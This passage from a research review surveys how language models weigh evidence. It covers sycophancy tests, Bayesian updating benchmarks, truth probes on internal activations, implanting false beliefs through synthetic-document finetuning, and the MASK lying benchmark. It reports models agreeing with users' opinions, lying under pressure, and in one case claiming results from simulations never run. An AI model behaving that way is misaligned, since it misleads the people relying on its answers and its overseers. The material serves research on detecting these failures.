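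*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases by varying who holds the opinion. A model estimates how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral or whether people in a given country would accept it. One version of the prompt contains evidence but no opinion. A second adds that a person with a randomly chosen first name believes in a certain outcome, and a third has the user state that belief instead, using "I believe". The paper measures sycophancy as the extra shift in the model's estimate when the belief is the user's rather than the named person's.

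The control makes a large difference for GPT-4o mini. The user's opinion raised the log odds of the outcome by 0.40 compared with no opinion, but a named person's opinion raised them by 0.32. A test without the named person would have attributed the whole shift to sycophancy. For Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, a named person's opinion had almost no effect, while the user's raised the log odds by 1.16, which multiplies the odds by about 3.2. For Claude Haiku 4.5, both effects were small, at 0.15 for the user's opinion and 0.08 for a named person's. The control isn't perfect, because a user may know more about the case than a stranger does, and a careful reasoner would then give the user's opinion more weight.

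Atwell and colleagues also trained the small Llama model on answers that fitted Bayes' rule. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a named person rose from about zero to 0.66. The trained model was therefore still easy to sway, but its answers depended less on who was speaking.

The study's other measure is the typical gap between reported and computed posteriors, and sycophancy can make this gap smaller. The user's opinion increased GPT-4o mini's error by 0.097 where the model had already moved too far, but reduced it by 0.104 where the model had moved too little, because there the opinion happened to push the answer the right way. The overall error hardly changed, so anyone who looked only at the total would miss the sycophancy. The measure is also flawed because the computed posterior leaves the opinion out. Any response to an informative opinion therefore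 counts as an error, although the study starts from the idea that an opinion can be evidence.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) kept the evidence the same and changed how the prompt introduced it. Each item has a caption describing a scene, a statement about the scene and a new sentence that makes the statement more or less likely. The prompt introduces the new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang tested fifteen configurations, each a model with particular settings, and collected the statement's probability before and after the new sentence in separate calls.

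When the prompt presented the sentence as something learned, the probability moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In thirteen configurations, it moved significantly less, by 2.0 to 8.9 points, when the prompt presented the sentence as something someone had said. GPT-6.1 Sol moved 25.3 points for learned information and 5.4 fewer for hearsay, so hearsay had about four-fifths of the effect. The study can't show whether four-fifths is right, because the human annotators marked only the direction of each sentence's effect, and Jhang makes no claim about how large an update should be.

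Discounting hearsay doesn't fully account for the models' behavior. GPT-6.1 Sol moved in the wrong direction for 9.2% of learned sentences and 11.7% of reported ones. With OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter model, only the supporting sentences had less effect when reported, whereas a general discount on hearsay would have weakened opposing sentences too. Supporting sentences raised the statement's probability by 14.4 points when learned and 4.7 when reported, while opposing sentences had the same effect either way.

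### What reasoning and tools change

Before comparing a model with Bayes' rule, a tester might check that its numbers obey the rules of probability. If a model gives one team a 0.6 chance of winning a final and the other team 0.5, a bettor who treats those numbers as fair prices would pay $1.10 in total for two tickets, one on each team, that each pay $1 if that team wins. Only one team can win, so the bettor loses $0.10 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

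Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in forecasts by three models. When they asked related questions in separate chats, more than half of the sets of answers were inconsistent for nearly every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked the questions in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. Imran and colleagues, like Jhang, measured priors and posteriors in separate calls, so some of the inconsistency in both studies' results may come from the model starting afresh each time.

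Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in two games. In 20 Questions, a model tries to identify an animal, and the researchers take the likelihoods from the model's own judgements. In ProteinWorld, the model uses experimental results to identify one of eight invented protein classes. The prompt gives the prior and fully describes how each class behaves, so the correct posterior doesn't depend on the model's judgements.

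Without written reasoning, all five models did badly in both games. By the end, they gave the right answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal Bayesian did when it chose its own questions or experiments. Reasoning before answering brought the models' posteriors very close to the correct ones in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal player. Reasoning also helped in 20 Questions, where Gemma's updates were mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

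In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the likelihoods have no exact formula, so the player needs to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this need, but without a way to run code it made crude approximations or reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a simulation, and its posteriors came close to the ideal.

These results show that a current model can apply Bayes' rule when the prompt supplies the probabilities it needs. They show less about whether it can judge the strength of evidence itself. A model reading a county register and a forum post isn't given the likelihoods, and most of the task is working out that the register warrants a likelihood ratio of sixteen to one and the forum post two to one.

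### Two models with the same answer

A prediction doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both expect heads half the time, but the next few tosses should change the first person's estimate far more. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the prediction the *content* of a belief. They define its *weight* as the number of new observations the belief counts as.

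For a coin with an unknown bias, an ideal reasoner who starts with no preference and has seen k heads in n tosses gives the next toss a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. Suppose the share of heads was π in the n old tosses and is κ in m new ones. The probability becomes:

p = (nπ + mκ + 1) / (n + m + 2)

Li and colleagues gave models different old and new evidence and fitted their answers to p = c + aπ + Sκ. Here a is the influence of the old evidence and S the influence of the new, so the weight is:

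w = m · a / S

For an ideal reasoner who sees 64 tosses and then 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, which gives a weight of 64.

The researchers presented the old evidence either as a record of every toss or as a summary of the totals. The two contain the same information about the coin and should have the same weight. They also used two questions that should get the same answer, asking for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or for the chance of heads on the next one. These are the weights of 64 tosses in four of the nine open models:

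| Model | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models gave 64 tosses the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when they saw them as a record, and between 9 and 151 when they saw them as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. For a more direct comparison, the team picked cases where the record and the summary had led to almost the same estimate, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four of the six models tested this way, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary.

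Li and colleagues think these models keep an answer without the evidence behind it and work out its weight again each time from the text in their context. Their results with reasoning support this. When three of the models wrote out the counts before answering, they gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were presented as a summary or a record, and a model that miscounted used its mistaken total. Among proprietary models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record.

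The team also directly tested how much models trust a source. The prompt gave a source's stated probability of heads and said that the source's earlier forecasts had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. A good reasoner would discount the less reliable source from the start and drop its claim once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models the team ran on its own machines, only Qwen3-32B did both.

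This limits what a single edited passage can show. Two models may give the same answer after reading it, but one may abandon that answer at the next contrary document while the other keeps it through ten. How easily further evidence would change an answer also matters for agents that replace long histories with short summaries, because a summary can preserve a conclusion but make it much easier or harder to overturn.

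### The order of the evidence

Multiplying odds by several likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order. A model should therefore be equally confident after reading the same documents in any order, unless the order itself carries information, as when a later notice replaces an earlier one. Reordering the documents is a convenient test because the tester doesn't need to know the correct posterior. If the order carries no information and the model's posterior still changes, at least one of the two posteriors is wrong.

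The order in which people see evidence often affects their judgement. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes Hogarth and Einhorn's finding that people sometimes give too much weight to early evidence and sometimes to late evidence. Order can affect language models too. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) puts one piece of evidence at the first, fourth, seventh or tenth place in a list and fills the other places with neutral text. In four of the models, the same evidence moved the stated probability further when it came first. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares language models with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating an unknown function from a few measurements. The Gaussian process ended in the same state whatever the order of the measurements, but the language models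 could end in different ones.

Cheng and colleagues used more natural evidence, from criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. They presented the same testimony in three rounds, with the items that favoured conviction either first or last. The models' decisions were partly independent of the order, and the larger models' probabilities correlated moderately with those from Bayes' rule.

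Training can help models weigh evidence. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, studied models that recommend flights after seeing which ones a user chose in earlier rounds. A model trained to copy an ideal Bayesian's recommendations agreed with them 84% of the time, compared with 69% for one trained on the user's actual choices. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model. It didn't affect the original model either, which had neither kind of training, but only because that model was close to guessing throughout. Passing an order test therefore means little unless the model also responds to the evidence.

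### Why the results disagree

Imran and colleagues found that larger models update more like Bayesians, but Li and colleagues found no such improvement in models of up to 397 billion parameters, and Atwell and colleagues found that size had little effect. Much of this disagreement is probably due to differences in what the studies measured. The coherence coefficient used by Imran and colleagues is higher when a model makes larger updates for stronger evidence, even if all the updates are too small, whereas Li and colleagues measure the size of the updates. Imran and colleagues similarly explain why their result differs from that of an earlier study by Fluri and colleagues, which measured error and found no improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

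The tasks also differ. A great deal of training text links Jane Austen to social observation, and larger models learn more such links. Counting 64 tosses and comparing them with sixteen more is closer to arithmetic. Imran and colleagues also tested only models that had not been trained as chat assistants, with no more than 15 billion parameters, so their trend may not continue in the systems people use.

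Written reasoning seems to matter more than model size for how well a model updates. In studies by Filbry and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, which used quite different tasks, models that updated poorly when they answered immediately came close to Bayes' rule after writing out the steps. A result from a model that had to answer immediately is therefore weak evidence about how the same model updates when it can reason first.

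### Whether the numbers are beliefs

All these tests assume that a model's probabilities mean something, but those probabilities change with how researchers obtain them. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models' estimates changed substantially depending on whether the likelihoods came before or after the prior and posterior. When Atwell and colleagues asked models how many times out of ten they would call a statement true, instead of how likely it was, GPT-4o mini's error rose from 0.20 to 0.42. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, OLMo-2's average movement fell from 20.0 points to 6.3, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell only from 25.3 to 22.8.

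A model's stated estimates can also differ from its own predictions. Li and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B a record of 64 tosses and found that its probability for the next toss closely followed the share of heads, while its stated estimate for the next hundred tosses hardly changed. When the prompt stated a probability of heads, the estimate changed but the next-toss probability did not. It is hard to say whether the estimate or the next-toss probability was the model's belief about the coin.

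Atwell and colleagues reply that they don't need to settle this. They treat the probabilities as "behavioral commitments", and a model that gives inconsistent probabilities gives poor advice whatever is happening inside it. That is a good defence when people will rely on the numbers, but it doesn't support conclusions about why a model changed its answer. It also leaves open whether a low score reflects poor updating or an awkward question, so a result deserves more trust if it holds when the researchers ask in a different way.

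### Testing without known likelihoods

Real questions seldom come with known likelihoods. Nobody has counted how often county registers misdate bridges, so a precise figure for the Varnholm entry would be invented. *AlphaBet* (2026), a system of forecasting agents, uses a prompt that forbids inventing likelihood ratios "to make an update look Bayesian". The prompt also tells an agent to consider whether a search result is reliable and whether it only repeats a source the agent has already used.

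A tester can still check the direction of an update, as Jhang does, or its relative size. Few people would dispute that the register should move a model further than the forum post, even if they disagree about how much further. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) relies on this kind of judgement. A model scores 1 out of 5 if it ignores important new evidence about a patient or moves the wrong way. It scores 5 if it revises the possible diagnoses in proportion to the evidence, accounts for how common they are and doesn't count related findings twice. These scores depend on the assessor's sense of proportion, as would any likelihoods the assessor made up.

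Another approach uses logic instead of probabilities. *AGM-Bench* tests models against the AGM theory of belief revision, a set of rules for changing a collection of beliefs when new information contradicts it. One of the rules, called Success, requires the revised collection to include the new information. The theory therefore covers how to revise beliefs after accepting a document, but not how to decide whether to accept it.

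Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, built a benchmark called BeliefTrack, in which a program can work out exactly what a model should conclude after every message. In one task, some sets of three numbers fit a hidden rule and others break it, and the model lists the candidate rules that are still possible. If the candidates are "the numbers ascend" and "the sum is greater than ten", and the model learns that 3, 8, 1 breaks the rule, it should eliminate the second candidate, because those numbers add up to twelve, and keep the first. In the other task, the model finds the fault in an electrical circuit from instrument readings.

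The benchmark tests for three mistakes. After learning that 4, 5, 6 obeys the rule, the model should keep its conclusion, because the ascending rule already predicted this. If a correction then says that 3, 8, 1 obeyed the rule after all, the model should drop the ascending rule and restore the other. And if somebody claims authority and urges a different answer without offering evidence, it should ignore them. Xu and colleagues call the corresponding errors *Failed Stay*, *Failed Update* and *Failed Isolation*. They ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if the model made the mistake even once. These are the failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B on the number task:

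| Version | Failed Stay | Failed Update | Failed Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47% | 60% | 84% |
| With instructions for tracking evidence | 49% | 69% | 81% |
| Trained on the number task | 6% | 8% | 19% |
| Trained on the circuit task | 31% | 34% | 42% |

Instructions hardly helped, and they made failures to update more common. The training used reinforcement learning to reward the model for listing the right candidates. It also reduced failures on the task the model hadn't practised, and the model ignored irrelevant remarks more often, although the training included none. This suggests the model learned something more general than the answers to one puzzle. Larger models make these mistakes too. In a pilot study of 135 number problems with irrelevant remarks, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 had error rates between 20% and 47%.

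BeliefTrack has exact answers because it fixes in advance what counts as evidence. In its number task, the examples alone determine which rules are possible, so a claim of authority is noise. But when a structural engineer questions a gauge reading, the remark may be the best evidence available. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter out such remarks could become less responsive to legitimate corrections.

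## The view that answers must be checked against internal representations

Suppose a model reads the altered register entry for the fictional Varnholm Bridge and answers 1934. It may now treat 1934 as the true date, or it may still treat 1931 as true and have given the document's date because the user seemed to want that. The answer is the same either way, but the difference could matter later, for example if the model calculates the bridge's age for a safety report and counts from 1931.

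Some researchers therefore want to check a model's answers against its internal representations. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue that a model that learns to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and that a model that learns to please human raters may write falsehoods the raters can't detect. In both cases the model could represent the right answer internally without giving it. Researchers who study only outputs sometimes acknowledge that a model's outputs and internal beliefs may differ. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), for example, measures what models say and do after reading articles on a topic, but leaves open whether their internal beliefs match.

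### How to build a truth probe

As a model processes text, each layer represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A truth probe takes the activations for a statement and returns a probability that the statement is true. To build one, a researcher needs statements with known truth values, a place in the model to read activations from, and a rule for finding the direction that separates true statements from false ones.

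Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". To decide which activations to read, they gave the language model LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. They then replaced the model's activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Some of the replacements that made the model favour "true" were on the statement's last word and full stop. The activations there seem to summarise the whole sentence, so they read the activations on the full stop, at layer 15.

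Their method, *mass-mean probing*, averages the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻) and takes the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x) = σ(θᵀx)

Here θ is the truth direction, and x is a new statement's activations minus the average for the dataset. The product θᵀx measures how far the statement lies along the direction, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then θ would be (2, 0). A new statement at (2.5, 4) becomes (0.5, 3) after subtracting the overall average of (2, 1), so its score is σ(1), or about 0.73. Its unusual second number doesn't affect the score, because true and false statements have the same average there.

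For new statements of the same kind as the training ones, Marks and Tegmark use p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the covariance of activations among statements with the same truth value. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces interference from features that overlap with truth. Logistic regression, a more common way to train a probe, builds a similar correction into the direction it learns. That direction can therefore classify statements well but differ from the one the model uses for truth.

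Mass-mean probing assumes that truth is the only consistent difference between the true and false sentences. If the true sentences also tended to be longer, θ would point partly toward length. The biggest worry is that the probe detects likely text, since true sentences are often more familiar. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained only to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind. By contrast, truth probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy in the two larger models.

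Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction θ by adding it to the activations of false statements and measuring how far the model's answer moved toward the one it gives for true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, a mass-mean direction from statements about cities and their negations moved the answer 85% of the way, and a logistic regression direction from the same data moved it 33%. But a mass-mean direction from text labeled only as likely or unlikely moved it 70% of the way, so changing a model's answers doesn't by itself show that a direction represents truth.

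### Finding a direction without labels

Labels are a problem when nobody knows the right answers. Burns and colleagues avoided them with *contrast-consistent search*, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method answers each question with both "Yes" and "No", giving a pair of statements x⁺ and x⁻. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for the "No" statements, so that the probe can't succeed just by recognising the last word. It then trains a probe p to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over the pairs:

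L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A useless probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy this, so the confidence loss penalizes a probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 and one that gives 0.5 twice both have a consistency loss of 0, but the confidence loss is 0.01 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

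The method assumes that truth is the most prominent feature that takes opposite values in the two halves of each pair. Any other feature with this property would fit the losses equally well, which sceptics emphasise. The losses also don't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy in their evaluation.

Across five models, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs. In a second test, closer to the problem of evidence, the researchers put several wrongly answered questions before the real one to get the model to continue the pattern. Most of the models did not, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The false examples changed UnifiedQA's answers but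 apparently not its internal representation of which answers were correct.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a program that predicts text would have a truth direction, and demonstrates it in a very small model. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that can distinguish the two kinds will predict the next sentence better.

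### Four outcomes after an edit

A tester can edit a passage, then record the model's answer and a probe's score for the original claim. In the bridge example, the original claim is that the bridge opened in 1931.

| Probe score | Stated answer | Likely reading | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The model now treats the new claim as true | The context altered what the probe measures |
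| Stays | Changes | The model is repeating the document or agreeing with the user | The probe reads only what the model learned in training |
| Changes | Stays | The evidence had an effect that the answer doesn't show | The probe reacts to any added text |
| Stays | Stays | The model ignored the passage or judged it too weak | The edit was too small for either measure to register |

The case in the second row is the main reason to hold this view. A test of answers needs an unreliable source to distinguish copying from weighing, but a probe might not, because it should stop giving the claim about 1931 a high score only if the model has accepted the new date. UnifiedQA's wrong answers also belong in this row.

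The table is a simplification because a probe score can fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without crossing any natural threshold between true and false. It also relies on the assumption that a probe responds only to relevant evidence.

### Changing a premise and watching the probe

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They gave models a premise followed by a hypothesis and read the probability that a probe assigned to the hypothesis. Some items come from EntailmentBank, a collection of school science questions. One question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter, and the hypothesis is that "June" is the correct answer. Other items come from SNLI, a collection of sentences about pictures. In one, the premise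 is that four children are playing in some water, and the hypothesis, which follows from it, is that the children are wet.

Each premise appeared in several versions. The prompt called it correct, called it incorrect, replaced its letters with random characters, swapped it for an unrelated premise, or left it out. The *premise effect* is the change that an affirmed premise makes:

PE = p(h; affirmed) − p(h)

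It should be positive when the premise supports the hypothesis and negative when the premise contradicts it. One error score records effects in the wrong direction. Four more check whether the probe is consistent with itself, each as a multiple of the premise effect:

E1 = |p(h; scrambled) − p(h)| / |PE|

E2 = |p(h; unrelated) − p(h)| / |PE|

E3 = max{[p(h; negated) − p(h)] / PE, 0}

E4 = |p(h; negated) − p(h; affirmed)| / |PE|

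E1 and E2 should be near zero because random characters and unrelated facts are not evidence. Suppose an affirmed premise raises the hypothesis's probability from 0.5 to 0.7, a shift of 0.2. If an unrelated premise moves it from 0.5 to 0.64 or 0.36, a shift of 0.14, then E2 is 0.14 / 0.2 = 0.7.

E3 and E4 describe two ways of treating a premise labeled "incorrect" in the prompt. A model that accepts this label should stop counting the premise as support, which keeps E3 at zero. A model that relies on its own assessment of the premise should ignore the label, which keeps E4 at zero. No probe that responds to premises can score zero on both.

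The team tested Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo with 7 billion, with and without training to follow instructions. They trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses with affirmed premises. These are the results for the mass-mean probes with the best accuracy on the smaller Llama model:

| Items and probe training | Supporting premise | Same, negated | No premise | Contradicting premise | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
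|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, no premises | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Science, with premises | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| Pictures, no premises | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Pictures, with premises | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The probes responded to relevant evidence. Even a probe trained without premises scored a science hypothesis 0.71 after a supporting premise and 0.31 after a contradicting one. But irrelevant text also changed the probes' scores substantially. Random characters and unrelated sentences affected the probe trained only on picture statements about as much as a real premise did. Training with premises reduced this problem, but unrelated text still had more than half the effect of relevant text. The larger Llama model was not consistently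 better.

On science questions, calling the supporting premise incorrect brought the score back to about 0.5, as if the premise had been removed. On pictures it made little difference, and the probe trained with premises still gave the hypothesis 0.79. The model has never seen the picture, so it has no basis for an opinion of the premise, even though a low E4 would usually suggest it was relying on one. More likely, the probe responded to the children and the water and was mostly unaffected by the word "incorrect".

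A probe trained with the team's own variant of contrast-consistent search classified 63% of the picture items correctly, although the premises hardly affected it. This was possible because the wording of the hypothesis in SNLI often reveals the answer. Accuracy alone therefore does not show whether a probe uses evidence.

Schouten and colleagues then intervened in the larger Llama model. They shifted the activations of affirmed premises toward "false" and measured the score of the hypothesis that followed. Supported hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable, as expected if the model uses this direction to draw the inference. The largest change was about ten percentage points, so the direction can only be part of the mechanism.

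The team also found no layer where a probe was both accurate and insensitive to the premises. A tester using the table of four outcomes therefore needs a separate run, without the document in the prompt, to learn what the model would represent as true without it. In the later layers, whether the prompt called a premise correct affected the instruction-trained OLMo more than the original. This suggests that training a model to follow instructions makes it more likely to represent as true what the prompt asserts. If so, probe and answer may change together in chat assistants partly because both follow the text.

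### Newer models and moving directions

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the closest newer study is *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026), which used four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. They took the difference between a model's activations when it was about to give a true completion and when it was about to give a false one. They did this with and without a passage, then measured the angle between the two differences. An angle of zero would mean that the passage had not changed the truth direction. They didn't repeat the test with negated premises.

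The angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and fell sharply in the middle ones, but never reached zero. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. In Llama, a contradicting passage turned the direction 13 to 22 degrees further than five kinds of irrelevant text did. The difference was much smaller in Qwen. On statements about disputed borders, the relevant passage turned Qwen's direction about 13 degrees less than a passage meant for another statement. In the smaller models, relevance affected the distance between true and false statements more than it affected the angle. So irrelevant text remains a problem, at least in models of this size. Neither the angle nor the distance reliably matched changes in the probability of the model's answer.

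If a passage rotates the truth direction, a probe built from prompts without passages will misread the model even when the model has handled the passage well. The instruction in the prompt can have a similar effect. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that asking a model whether a statement is correct changes the geometry of the probes.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, give a more troubling example from Gemma 3 27B. They told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a conversation in which it answered questions wrongly. A probe for factual answers soon scored the false answers above the true ones. The researchers concluded that the probe might be detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a better one on both normal and opposite-day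 prompts.

The better probe also reversed during longer conversations. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious, and in another it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about these subjects as factual and true answers as not factual. Its readings for basic science stayed roughly the same, so a tester who checked the probe only on unrelated facts would have found nothing wrong. The researchers replayed scripts from elsewhere, so Gemma hadn't produced these conversations itself. A science fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt presented it as a story.

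Nobody had given Gemma evidence that it was a god, so a change in both the probe's reading and the answer could mean that a model is playing along. A tester therefore needs a control conversation that is just as long and insistent but contains no evidence.

### Whether implanted facts look true

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make models believe false things and then checked how deep the belief went. They used three methods. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of twenty written by another model. The second edited the weights associated with a particular fact. The third, *synthetic document finetuning*, trained the model further on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents from a world in which the false claim is true. The false claims ranged from the plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group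 of countries in January 2025, to the absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The researchers trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general knowledge questions, using layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B. After either the persuasive prompt or the invented documents, the probe classified most of the false claims as true and the corresponding real facts as false. Of the false claims, it tended to classify only the most absurd as false.

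Yet the two methods had very different effects on behaviour. Models that had the falsehood only in their prompt used it in related tasks, but often gave it up when told to answer from common sense or when another model argued against it. Models trained on the documents mostly kept it, and longer reasoning made little difference. The probe's score didn't reveal this difference because it doesn't measure how much contrary evidence it would take to change the model's answer.

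Slocum and colleagues also built a stricter *adversarial probe*. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, combined these with 20 real facts they hadn't implanted, and looked for any direction that separated false from true. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. The implanted true facts are an important control because without them a probe could succeed by recognising facts that came from synthetic documents.

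This probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the false events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. A linear probe, at least, could not distinguish these plausible falsehoods from real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a falsehood doesn't show that the model disbelieves it, since a model may represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. They found that one adversarial probe partly detected how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents did contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

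### Claims made in character

A model playing Darwin in 1882 will assert that light travels through an aether. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether the model also comes to represent such claims internally as true. They used ten historical figures and five general types of people from the past. For each, they compared false claims the person would have accepted with false claims on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

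They set each probe's scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1, then measured how far the persona's false beliefs rose. They also had the model assert a claim and challenged it, or asked a later question that depended on the claim. For comparison, they included a model with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, leads to harmful behaviour on other subjects too. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

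| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the persona's voice | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rise in probe score in the last row is for different claims, namely falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other rows.

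After training on answers in the persona's voice, the model identified itself as the right person 98% of the time, but it usually withdrew the false claims when challenged, often while staying in character. This is the outcome in the second row of the table, and the behavioural tests support the probe's reading. A persona prompt without further training gave a similar result.

The results for Open Character Training are harder to interpret. This method teaches a model a character's outlook through a written constitution and then trains it on its own reflections. The resulting model defended its claims about as often as the misaligned one did, but its probe scores rose less than half as much. A tester would probably have called this role-play from the probe alone and belief from the behaviour alone. Across individual statements, the two measures agreed weakly. Within the fine-tuned personas,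 the model defended about 7% of claims with a probe score one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that each measure is misleading by itself and that the two are more informative together.

Their results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, who found that prompts alone could make an ordinary probe classify falsehoods as true. The prompts probably account for much of the difference. Slocum and colleagues chose the prompts with the strongest arguments for a particular falsehood, while a persona prompt describes a character and gives the model no reason to think that the aether exists. If so, the probes detected something about the support for a claim as well as the instruction to assert it. The probes also differed, but Sturgeon and colleagues obtained similar results when they placed the statements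 in the conversation as Slocum and colleagues had.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for every model whose weights had changed, because emergent misalignment had rotated the truth direction considerably. Other testers should do the same, though it takes extra work and requires access to activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models.

### Checking without a probe

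A tester without access to activations can still compare a model's answer under pressure with its answer in neutral conditions. The MASK benchmark by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) does this with 1,500 examples, including one about whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement. The tester also asks about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from this belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. The scoring checks only whether the statement differs from the belief, because in these situations such a statement would be meant to mislead.

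This separates honesty from accuracy. A model that sincerely gives the wrong poverty rate under both conditions is inaccurate but honest. Among ten models from 2024 and early 2025, which are now well out of date, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Another language model extracted the claims from the answers, and the final verdicts agreed with human labels in 86% of 150 checked cases, so small differences between models mean little.

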